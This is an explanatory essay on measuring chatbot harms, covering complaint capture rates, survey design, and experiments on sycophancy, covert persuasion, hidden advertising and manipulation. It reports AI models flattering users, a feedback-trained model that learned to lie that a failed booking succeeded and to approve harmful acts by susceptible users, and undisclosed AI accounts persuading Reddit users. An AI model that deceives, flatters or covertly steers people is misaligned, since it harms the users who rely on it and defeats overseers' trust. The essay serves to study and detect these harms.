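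Meta disputes what such surveys show. In a 2025 deposition, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" (Reuters, *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude or sexual images*, 2026). A spokesman stressed that the 19% figure came from asking users about their experiences, not from a review of posts (Claims Journal, *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images*, 2026). At the August trial, Meta's lawyer said that an internal 2021 survey cited by the states had also found that 41% of teenagers were positive about their use (Canakci, *Meta on trial*, 2026). Meta settled for up to $17.1 billion eight days after the trial opened, so the court never ruled on the numbers. The company denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*,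 2026).

Mosseri has a point, since Meta's researchers first estimated that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, then revised the figure to 13%. But even if the survey had counted twice as many bad experiences as really happened, the capture rate would rise only from 1% to 2%, assuming the same number of reports.

The settlement consists mostly of measures such as daily time limits, a night-time block and age checks, but it also covers complaints from teenagers. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a better reporting tool and a duty to answer 90% of its reports within six hours. Better tools can matter. Béjar says that when his Facebook team rewrote its support questions in language tested with teenagers, the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed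 them rose from 11% to 82%. He had also asked the Senate for regular surveys of teenagers, with published results, but the attorney general's list doesn't include them.

### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

A survey misses cases too, because people forget, skip questions or prefer not to say. *Capture-recapture* estimates the total from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count the fish in a pond. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch is marked. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the pond.

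For harms, the complaint log is the first catch and the survey is the second:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 is the number of people who complained, n2 the number of cases the survey found, m the number of people in both lists, and N the estimated total. If 60 people complained, the survey found 80 cases, and 6 people appear in both lists, N is 60 × 80 / 6 = 800. The capture rate is 60/800, or 7.5%, which equals 6/80, the share of people in the survey list who had complained. The two lists together contain 134 people, which leaves an estimated 666 in neither.

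With only six matches, the result is very uncertain. Five matches would give an estimate of 960 cases, and seven would give 686. A standard 95% interval for 6 out of 80 runs from about 3.5% to 15.4%, which corresponds to roughly 390 to 1,700 cases. Developers who want a tighter estimate need a survey large enough to produce dozens of matches.

Unlike scaling up a survey, capture-recapture gives the same estimate even if some harmed people keep quiet in the survey, as long as those who complained earlier are just as likely to keep quiet as those who didn't. Suppose the 80 cases came from a random tenth of all users, so that scaling up also gives 800. If half of each group keeps quiet, the survey finds 40 cases with 3 matches. Scaling up then gives 400, but capture-recapture still gives 60 × 40 / 3 = 800.

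That works only if complaining and turning up in the survey are independent, and they probably aren't. Attentive, talkative people are more likely to do both. Imagine that the chatbot has really harmed 2,000 people, 400 of them talkative and 1,600 quiet:

| | Harmed | Complained | Found by survey | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 400 | 50 | 48 | 6 |
| Quiet | 1,600 | 10 | 32 | 0.2 |
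| Total | 2,000 | 60 | 80 | about 6 |

The investigator sees the same 60, 80 and 6 as before and again calculates 800, but the true total is 2,000 and the true capture rate is 3%. The talkative group supplies nearly all the matches, so the overlap m is larger than chance would produce in the whole population, which makes the estimate of N too small. Estimating each group separately would solve this in principle. For the talkative users, 50 × 48 / 6 gives the correct 400. For the quiet users, the expected number of matches is only 0.2, so the investigator will usually find none and can't calculate an estimate, because the formula would divide by zero.

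The estimate can also be too high. People who complained may have left the product before the survey, or may refuse to describe the same trouble twice. Failing to recognize that two records belong to one person also lowers m and inflates the total. In most surveys of chatbot users, I expect the talkative-user problem to have the larger effect, which would make the estimate a rough minimum. Asking respondents whether they complained, as the crime survey does, avoids the matching, though some will say they reported things they only meant to report.

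### Wording the survey

The survey question "Has the chatbot harmed you?" has the same weakness as the complaint form, because respondents have to notice the harm and blame the product before answering yes. Questions about events require less judgment. Instagram's survey partly took this approach. To measure bullying, it asked whether anyone had insulted, threatened or excluded the respondent, without using the word "bullying". But it also asked whether people had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, which still required them to work out the cause.

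Some possible questions for chatbot users:

| Asks for a verdict | Asks about an event |
|---|---|
| Has the chatbot damaged your friendships? | In the last three months, did you stop seeing a friend you used to see regularly? |
| Has a chatbot given you bad medical advice? | In the last 30 days, did you stop or change a medicine after asking a chatbot about it? |
| Do you use the chatbot too much? | In the last 7 days, on how many nights did you go to bed later than planned because you were using it? |

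The question about friends doesn't mention the chatbot, so a user who suspects nothing can still answer it accurately. But people lose friends for many reasons. If 5% of users and 4% of otherwise similar non-users stopped seeing a friend, the chatbot accounts for about one percentage point, or 10,000 people per million users. With 100 complaints per million users, the capture rate is then 1%, whereas dividing by all 50,000 users who stopped seeing a friend would give 0.2%. Nobody can tell which 10,000 people the chatbot affected, so the investigator can't match them to complaints and has to rely on the comparison group.

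Every question also needs a *reference period*, the time it covers. When the period is long, people forget minor events in it and mistakenly include memorable ones that happened earlier. Instagram's survey offered the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago", so respondents could report older events without counting them in the past week. A week is suitable for asking about a frightening answer or a late night, but too short for asking about the end of a friendship, which usually takes months.

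The complaints must cover the same period as the survey. Dividing one month's complaints by a year's worth of survey cases makes the share captured look twelve times smaller than it is. Multiplying a weekly figure by four doesn't give a monthly one either, because the same people may be affected in more than one week. If 13% of young teenagers receive an unwanted advance each week and all of them face the same risk every week, 1 − 0.87^4, or 43%, receive at least one in four weeks. If the same teenagers receive them every week, the monthly figure is still 13%, so a survey question meant to produce a monthly figure has to cover the whole month.

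Small changes in wording can shift the answers, so the size of the shift is worth measuring. When the Bureau of Justice Statistics redesigned its crime questionnaire, it gave the old and new versions to separate parts of its 2024 sample (*Criminal Victimization, 2024*). A developer can do the same with two versions of a question about friends or sleep.

### Harms that neither source can find

A survey of this kind finds harms that people noticed but did not report. Harms that nobody notices appear in neither the complaint log nor the survey, so capture-recapture can't recover them. If only 30% of victims notice a harm, the 800 cases in the worked example are just the noticed ones, and the real total is nearly 2,700.

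Trained observers also have difficulty recognizing harms. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives* describes a survey in which 43 of the 55 health professionals who had never reported a drug reaction said they would have reported one if they had recognized it. Some may never have seen a case, but others probably saw one and mistook it for something else.

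Asking people about events helps when they notice an event but not its cause, as with the loss of a friend. It doesn't help with a columnist whose opinion on school funding shifted without her noticing while she used a writing assistant. She won't complain, and if asked in a survey whether a chatbot has changed her views, she will say no. With no complaints, no survey cases and no matches, the formula gives 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined but easily mistaken for zero harm on a dashboard. To detect this kind of influence, researchers have to measure opinions directly and compare people who received the assistant's suggestions with people who did not.

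## Checking whether user ratings reward the harm

If the columnist's assistant writes well, she will probably give it a thumbs up, and her rating will count in favour of the product that changed her mind. Sharma and colleagues found above-average ratings for risky Claude conversations, which fits this pattern. But we would need an experiment, rather than records like these, to tell whether the chatbot's behaviour caused both the approval and the damage.

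### Comparing ratings with outcomes

Researchers vary one suspected behaviour, such as flattery, while keeping everything else as constant as they can. They collect ratings and measure an independent outcome for the same people, then check whether the two disagree.

1. Prepare two versions of one model that differ only in the suspected behaviour. The usual way is to change the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Check that the versions don't also differ in length or politeness.
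2. Assign users to a version by chance, without telling them which one they have.
3. After the conversation, ask for whatever rating the developer relies on.
4. Measure an outcome that doesn't depend on the user's opinion of the chatbot, such as whether a novice's debugged program runs, or whether two friends are still speaking a month later.
5. Compare the versions on both measures.

| | Outcome improves | Outcome gets worse |
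|---|---|---|
| **Ratings rise** | Ratings are a fair guide to this behaviour | Ratings reward the harm |
| **Ratings fall** | Ratings punish something useful, such as blunt criticism | Ratings should reveal the harm |

A study usually needs more people to detect a difference in the outcome than in the rating. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the conventional 5% significance level, each group needs about 16/d² people. That is 64 people for a difference of 0.5, which is plausible for a rating, but 400 for a difference of 0.2. A small study can therefore easily find that users like the flattery but miss its effect on them.

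### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran a small test of this kind, but without an outcome measure, before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. GPT-4o was a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI first explained the sycophancy that followed in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

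OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, adjusting them so that their answers earn higher scores from several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Neither account describes retraining the model without the ratings signal, so it is likely but not proven that the ratings contributed.

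Before release, the automated evaluations looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. These users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the model because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

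All three A/B measures record whether people like and use the product, so they could not have shown that the chatbot was flattering users into bad decisions, no matter how many people took part.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

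In this case users did complain. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one of them objected to "absurd, unearned praise" that called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and got them. That user was testing the model, but someone who really had an eating disorder might have been grateful for the affirmations.

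The flattery was obvious, and it arrived within two days, while people still remembered how ChatGPT had talked the week before. The size of the release also helped. If one user in 10,000 complains in public, a trial with 10,000 people produces one complaint and a release to 500 million produces 50,000. I doubt the complaints would have forced a rollback within days if the same change had come in small steps over a year.

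OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its earlier account, it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if users come to regret the flattery, but not if they remain happy with it, as the composer did with his symphony.

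### Higher ratings and fewer apologies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured both ratings and outcomes in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They reported that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. The 2026 journal version gives 49%.

These figures appear to be percentage points. On general advice questions, human advisers approved of the user's action in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%, a difference of 48 points. On Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author in 51% of cases and humans in 0%, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. The rates for advice questions count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, which left 885 of 3,027 for the median model, though the researchers found the same pattern with other ways of counting.

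The preprint reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. The researchers preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. In one, 804 people imagined being the author of one of four such Reddit posts, then read an AI answer that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. In the system prompt, the researchers instructed the model to treat each person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

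Everyone then rated the answers and said how much they agreed that they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table shows the effect of the flattering version, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Would use the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
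| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −0.49 |

For real conflicts, the flattering model raised rated quality by about 9% and lowered willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%. People also trusted the flattering model more. A team that based its decision on an A/B test of thumbs ratings would have released it.

The journal version adds an experiment with 801 people, half of whom believed that a human had written the answer. People who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it influenced them just as much. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving answer, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Participants called the flattering model "objective" and "fair" about as often as the disapproving one, so asking them whether the chatbot was biased wouldn't have revealed the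 flattery.

The main weakness is that no participants talked to a neutral model. Some of the difference may come from the disapproving version, which could have made people feel sorry for things that weren't their fault. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say that readers often took "neutral" answers as approval. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous disputes, so some participants presumably owed no apology. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because outsiders had judged them, but the participants had no real friendship at risk.

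### Three weeks of flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral model and followed people for longer. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. Every version used the same 2024 release of GPT-4o, but the neutral version's answers went through a second pass that removed approving language.

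In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and said what help they wanted with it, either from someone close to them or from an AI. Those asked about someone close valued emotional support (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) much more than those asked about an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed their problem with the flattering or the neutral version. The flattering version scored higher on both kinds of support (d = 0.54 and 0.73) but not detectably higher on practical advice. In the third, 592 people predicted how discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative would go. After the flattering version, they expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

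The fourth study, the three-week trial, assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Chatbot users had 12 conversations about dilemmas in which approval might do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. After each session, users of the flattering chatbot felt better and more understood than users of the neutral one, found the conversation more helpful, and were more inclined to act on the advice.

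Yet over the three weeks they reported lower satisfaction with their real social contact than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). They spent no less time with other people. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family, and the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

A difference of 0.19 points is small. If you picked one person from each group at random, the neutral user would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The difference could still matter across hundreds of millions of users if it lasts, but a three-week trial is too short to show whether it grows or fades.

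The social satisfaction result is also less secure than the headline suggests. The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not as one of their four main outcomes. Of those four, only the preference for AI over human advice shifted. There was no significant effect on feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility or rating oneself above the average person. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The researchers corrected the satisfaction result (adjusted p = 0.022) for comparisons between versions of the chatbot, but apparently not for the number of outcomes they measured.

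Other results make this finding more believable. The third study found an effect in the same direction after a single conversation. In the trial, Ibrahim and colleagues traced 41% of the fall in satisfaction to a narrower gap between how understood people felt by the chatbot and by other people. This is suggestive, but they couldn't randomly assign how understood people felt. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, they found no sign that flattery made users blame the other person in a conflict. Among chatbot users, 15.7% dropped out of the trial, and the rate didn't differ significantly between the versions.

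The trial tracked satisfaction weekly, but the group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, so we can't tell whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it. I consider the higher ratings well established and the drop in satisfaction plausible enough to investigate further. A repeat trial with satisfaction as its main outcome would resolve most of the uncertainty.

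In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled versions and chose one to continue with. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. OpenAI had promised users a choice of personalities after the GPT-4o episode, and this result suggests that most people would choose the flattering one, at least after three exchanges.

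### What training on ratings produces

These experiments show that people reward flattery, but not that training a model on their ratings makes it worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

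In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked being told about it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, the assistant played a therapist to users who wanted approval for violence, theft or drug use, and it learned to give them that approval.

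The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. It often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but barely reduced the behaviour. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

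Investigators who looked only at averages would also miss this pattern of harm in the ratings-against-outcomes test. Suppose the outcome falls by a full standard deviation for 2% of users and stays the same for the rest. The average then falls by 0.02 standard deviations, and by the 16/d² rule, investigators would need 40,000 people in each group to detect that change. It is better to recruit likely victims separately or to simulate them.

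However, real users may give a manipulative model fewer clues about whether they are susceptible than the simulated users did. The researchers had another model write backgrounds suggesting that susceptible users were gullible or overdependent and that the others made their own decisions.

Since then, developers have seen milder versions of this with real feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn "love" reactions. Users tend to give these when they end a conversation, and the model learned to end conversations. In the most strongly trained version, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and follow-up questions fell by about half. Meta had similar difficulties with predicted thumbs ratings, and *CharacterFlywheel* still calls using such signals effectively in reinforcement learning an open research question. Neither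 paper shows a model singling out susceptible people, and the evidence for that still comes from simulation.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta question how far human feedback explains sycophancy. They had a language model grade answers in three large collections of human preferences. Where the model rated one answer more agreeable than the other, people preferred it about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. Often the user had been right, so agreement was appropriate.

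The collections differed sharply when a user made an invalid moral claim. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, voters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries compared answers, they preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points. Thumbs ratings also come from ordinary users judging answers to their own questions, so I expect them to resemble Chatbot Arena votes.

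Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect after training. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This fits OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. It also means testing a model without memory can understate the sycophancy regular users get.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can amplify a small bias in user ratings into a larger bias in the model, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues. Suppose, for illustration, that people choose flattering answers over otherwise equal ones 55% of the time. A preference model will then score flattery higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Developers commonly train a chatbot to maximize this score minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from the original model. At the optimum, this multiplies the odds of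 a flattering answer by e^(0.20/λ). If λ is 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, and a model that used to flatter in 20% of its answers would now do so in 65%.

### Users who catch the flattery and users who want it

In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues analysed, some users tested ChatGPT by giving it business ideas they knew were weak, to see whether it would praise them. Others posed as a different person, asked Claude or Gemini the same question, or reworded it to see whether the answer reversed. These checks all give the user something to compare the praise with. Developers could automate most of them, for instance by submitting each business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and counting how often the verdict changes.

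Noticing the flattery didn't always make people want less of it. Some users dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation valued the affirmation, and said it had helped them recognize abuse or get through a crisis. Some credited it with saving lives. One, who claimed to work in mental health, described it as healing. Another compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgment. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy altogether may be a mistake, and that it might have therapeutic uses under professional supervision.

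These reports come from satisfied users, and the ratings-against-outcomes test is meant to check such evidence. But these users may be right about their own cases. Ibrahim and colleagues chose dilemmas in which approval could do damage, so their trial is weak evidence about someone who is trying to leave a violent partner and keeps being told that she is overreacting. She may need the same reassurance that would harm a man who bullies his flatmate. An investigator should therefore run the test separately for users whose view of the situation is sound and for users whose view is not. Both groups may rate the flattering version higher even if it improves outcomes in one group and worsens them in the other, and the average outcome across all users could then show no effect.

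## Testing for persuasion and errors that users do not notice

Some ChatGPT users learned to recognize flattery by its tone. A columnist has no such cue when her writing assistant keeps completing her sentences in favor of one view, and neither does a patient who reads a fluent but wrong answer about a rash. *Covert influence* is a change in belief, attitude or choice that the person affected does not detect or does not trace to its source. An experiment can establish that such a change happened, though whether it is a harm is a separate question.

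### A test that does not give itself away

As in the test of ratings against outcomes, researchers randomly assign people to one of two assistants, here a slanted one and a neutral one. Afterwards they measure people's attitudes or, if they are studying errors, their accuracy on questions with known answers. They ask people what they noticed only after taking these measurements.

The comparison group should use a neutral assistant rather than no assistant, because using any assistant may change how people think about a topic. Testing two assistants with opposite slants also helps. If one moves people towards a policy and the other away from it, the novelty of the tool can't explain both results.

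Measuring people's attitudes beforehand reduces the number of participants a study needs. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the number needed to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations by about half, from 400 per group to roughly 200. But people who have just stated an opinion tend to stick to it, and a question about school funding just before an essay on school funding reveals what the study is about. Researchers can ask the question several weeks earlier, hide it among unrelated ones, or leave it out and recruit more people.

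Perceptual judgments are easier to measure in advance, because people can't remember hundreds of answers well enough to repeat them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. They completed 150 trials alone before working with a biased algorithm. When the algorithm disagreed with them, they changed their answer 32.72% of the time.

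Researchers find out what participants noticed by asking increasingly pointed questions, without letting anyone go back and change an earlier answer. For the columnist's assistant, the interview might run like this:

| Order | Question | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What do you think this study was about? | Whether she guessed its purpose |
| 2 | Did anything about the assistant strike you? | What she noticed and thinks worth mentioning |
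| 3 | Did its suggestions favour one side? Which? | What she recalls when prompted |
| 4 | Some people had a slanted assistant. Do you think you did? | A suspicion too weak to volunteer |
| 5 | Did it affect your own opinion? | Whether she traces the change to the assistant |

Asking question 3 before the attitude survey would spoil the test. People who had not noticed a slant would start looking for one, and some would adjust their answers to compensate for it or to show their independence. The survey would then measure the combined effect of the assistant and the warning implied by the question.

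Someone who doesn't mention a slant may still have noticed it. She may have thought it unimportant, forgotten it, or not wanted to criticize the researchers' software. Questions 3 and 4 are therefore necessary, but they suggest that there was a slant, and some people will then claim to have seen one. The neutral group shows how often this happens. If 30% of the slanted group name the correct side, and 12% of the neutral group name the same side when there was no slant to see, then about 20% of the slanted group noticed the slant, since (0.30 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.20.

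The strongest evidence of covert influence would be an effect of similar size among people who noticed nothing. However, researchers can't assign noticing by chance. People who spot a slant often disagree with it, so they might have resisted it anyway, and nobody can tell which members of the neutral group would have noticed. A safer approach starts from the average effect across everyone:

average effect = (share who noticed × their effect) + (share who did not × their effect)

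If the average shift was 0.2 standard deviations and only the 20% who noticed were affected, those people must have shifted by a full standard deviation on average, which would be a huge change after a few minutes of writing.

### Slanted writing assistants

Later work builds on an experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For one group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media was good, and for the other, that it was bad. Participants could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them.

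People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media was good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains part of this, since people who finished quickly were more affected. But the assistants still affected what people wrote when they spent four to six minutes on five sentences (d = 0.34).

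The assistants also changed participants' opinions. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinions the other way (d = 0.19). Most participants did not notice the slant. Only 10% of those whose likely opinion matched the assistant's said that its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose likely opinion it contradicted.

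Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinion before the writing task, so that they wouldn't commit themselves to a position. At the end, they asked participants what they had thought beforehand. The assistant had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation, so an investigator can't find out what people originally thought by asking them later.

The study had no neutral assistant, although the opposite effects of the two slants largely make up for that. The awareness question also asked about two things at once, so a participant who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided might well have agreed that they were "balanced and reasonable". The figures may therefore understate how many people noticed the slant.

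Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended the work in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, whose stated attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* puts the shift at nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions shifted too, and the assistant had a stronger effect than a static list. The Transmitter reports that the topics included the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and that most participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", the same wording as before, which combines two judgements.

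The researchers tried warning participants about the danger in advance and explaining it afterwards, because both often protect people against misinformation, but "nothing helped," Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Scientific American. This matters for product design, and also for the ethics of such experiments, because participants may go home with the opinion the deception gave them even if a researcher explains it at the end.

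Warnings also fail to make people more careful about what they publish under their own names. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tested pop-up warnings on 669 writers, including one that said AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Without a warning, 57.8% of writers preferred the AI's version of their paragraph to their own. The warnings did not reliably change that share or how often writers edited the AI's version. A writer's approval of a text is therefore weak evidence that it says what she thinks.

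People do resist some slants. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) tested how readers responded to Google autocomplete statements about men and women. Readers who did not know where the statements came from agreed more with unbiased ones than with biased ones. But the bias in those statements was strong, which made it easier to recognize than a consistent slant in otherwise sensible suggestions.

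### Hidden advertising and covert goals

Advertising is a convenient subject for these tests because researchers can count purchases instead of asking about attitudes. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The participants did not know that the researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better on average than the others, and people who ignored the promotion would have picked one about 20% of the time.

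With the chatbot, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% with the search engine, where promotion had little effect. Most participants failed to detect any steering, and detection accuracy fell below 10% when the model was instructed to conceal its intent. Labelling books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect. However, people may defer to a chatbot more readily when choosing a free book than when choosing a mortgage.

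*Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment with 179 people, also found that people often miss disclosures. Even when the chatbot disclosed its advertising, 49.15% of participants noticed no ads. Without the disclosure, people found answers with ads more credible and helpful than answers without them, so user ratings would have favoured the hidden ads.

Google DeepMind has run the largest of these tests. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as steering investors to a riskier fund. With one group, the model was also told to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. With a second group, it had only the goal and was told not to deceive. A third group read information cards instead. Participants reported their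 beliefs on a 100-point scale before and after, then decided whether to sign a petition, invest part of a bonus, or give some of it up for a trial of a food supplement. The petition, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

The model influenced people most on finance, less on public policy and least on health, and results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from one topic in one country holds for other topics or countries. The cards were slanted too, so comparing the model with them measures how much the conversation added to one-sided reading and understates the total effect of the slant. In the health test, the model without tactical instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference.

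On public policy, the version instructed to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its messages, compared with 8.8% for the other version, but people were about equally likely to change their minds with either. People were less persuaded when the model appealed to guilt and fear, although it may have used these appeals mainly when people resisted. A developer therefore can't estimate the effect on users by counting manipulative phrases in transcripts.

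Akbulut and colleagues asked participants how objective the model had seemed, but their main results combine people who may have noticed its attempts to persuade them with people who did not. Adding the staged interview would show how much of the effect occurred without participants noticing the persuasion.

### The Reddit experiment

People in all these studies knew that they were in an experiment, but members of Reddit's r/changemyview forum did not know that University of Zurich researchers were running AI accounts there between November 2024 and March 2025. The forum's nearly four million members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some posts, the researchers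 first used a second model to infer the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier messages, so that the reply could be tailored to them.

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) claimed that the comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. It also reported that no member had raised concerns that an AI was writing the comments.

The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards, and the moderators told members on 26 April 2025. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first considered blocking publication disproportionate. After a public outcry and Reddit's threat of legal action, the researchers decided not to publish, so the results never went through peer review.

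The episode shows that AI accounts could take part in real arguments on a large forum for months without being publicly exposed. It is much weaker evidence of how persuasive they were. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different versions of the AI, but not to either an AI or a human, and human commenters choose which posts to answer. Giving a delta is also a public courtesy, and nobody measured whether the poster still held the new opinion a week later.

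The claim that nobody noticed is even weaker. Members could not answer a staged interview about an experiment they had never heard of, and the forum discourages accusing others of bad faith, so anyone who suspected a bot had reason to keep quiet. Researchers can avoid many of these problems by recruiting volunteers for a study and explaining its exact purpose later. This is somewhat less realistic, but researchers can ask questions afterwards, and participants have agreed to take part.

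### Open persuasion

The Reddit comments hid who was speaking, but readers could still see the arguments and look for flaws. Arguments of this kind can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. Debaters who had reached the semifinals or better in major international competitions moved people's agreement with a British policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

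The models' advantage came largely from how much they said. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

These figures are a poor guide to covert influence, which is a different skill from open persuasion. The models had instructions to persuade, and people talked with them for a median of 14 minutes, whereas a slanted writing assistant can influence users without arguing.

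Yet even when persuasion was open, people had trouble noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). False claims, like true ones, were also associated with people feeling that they had learned a lot.

### Wrong answers that users accept
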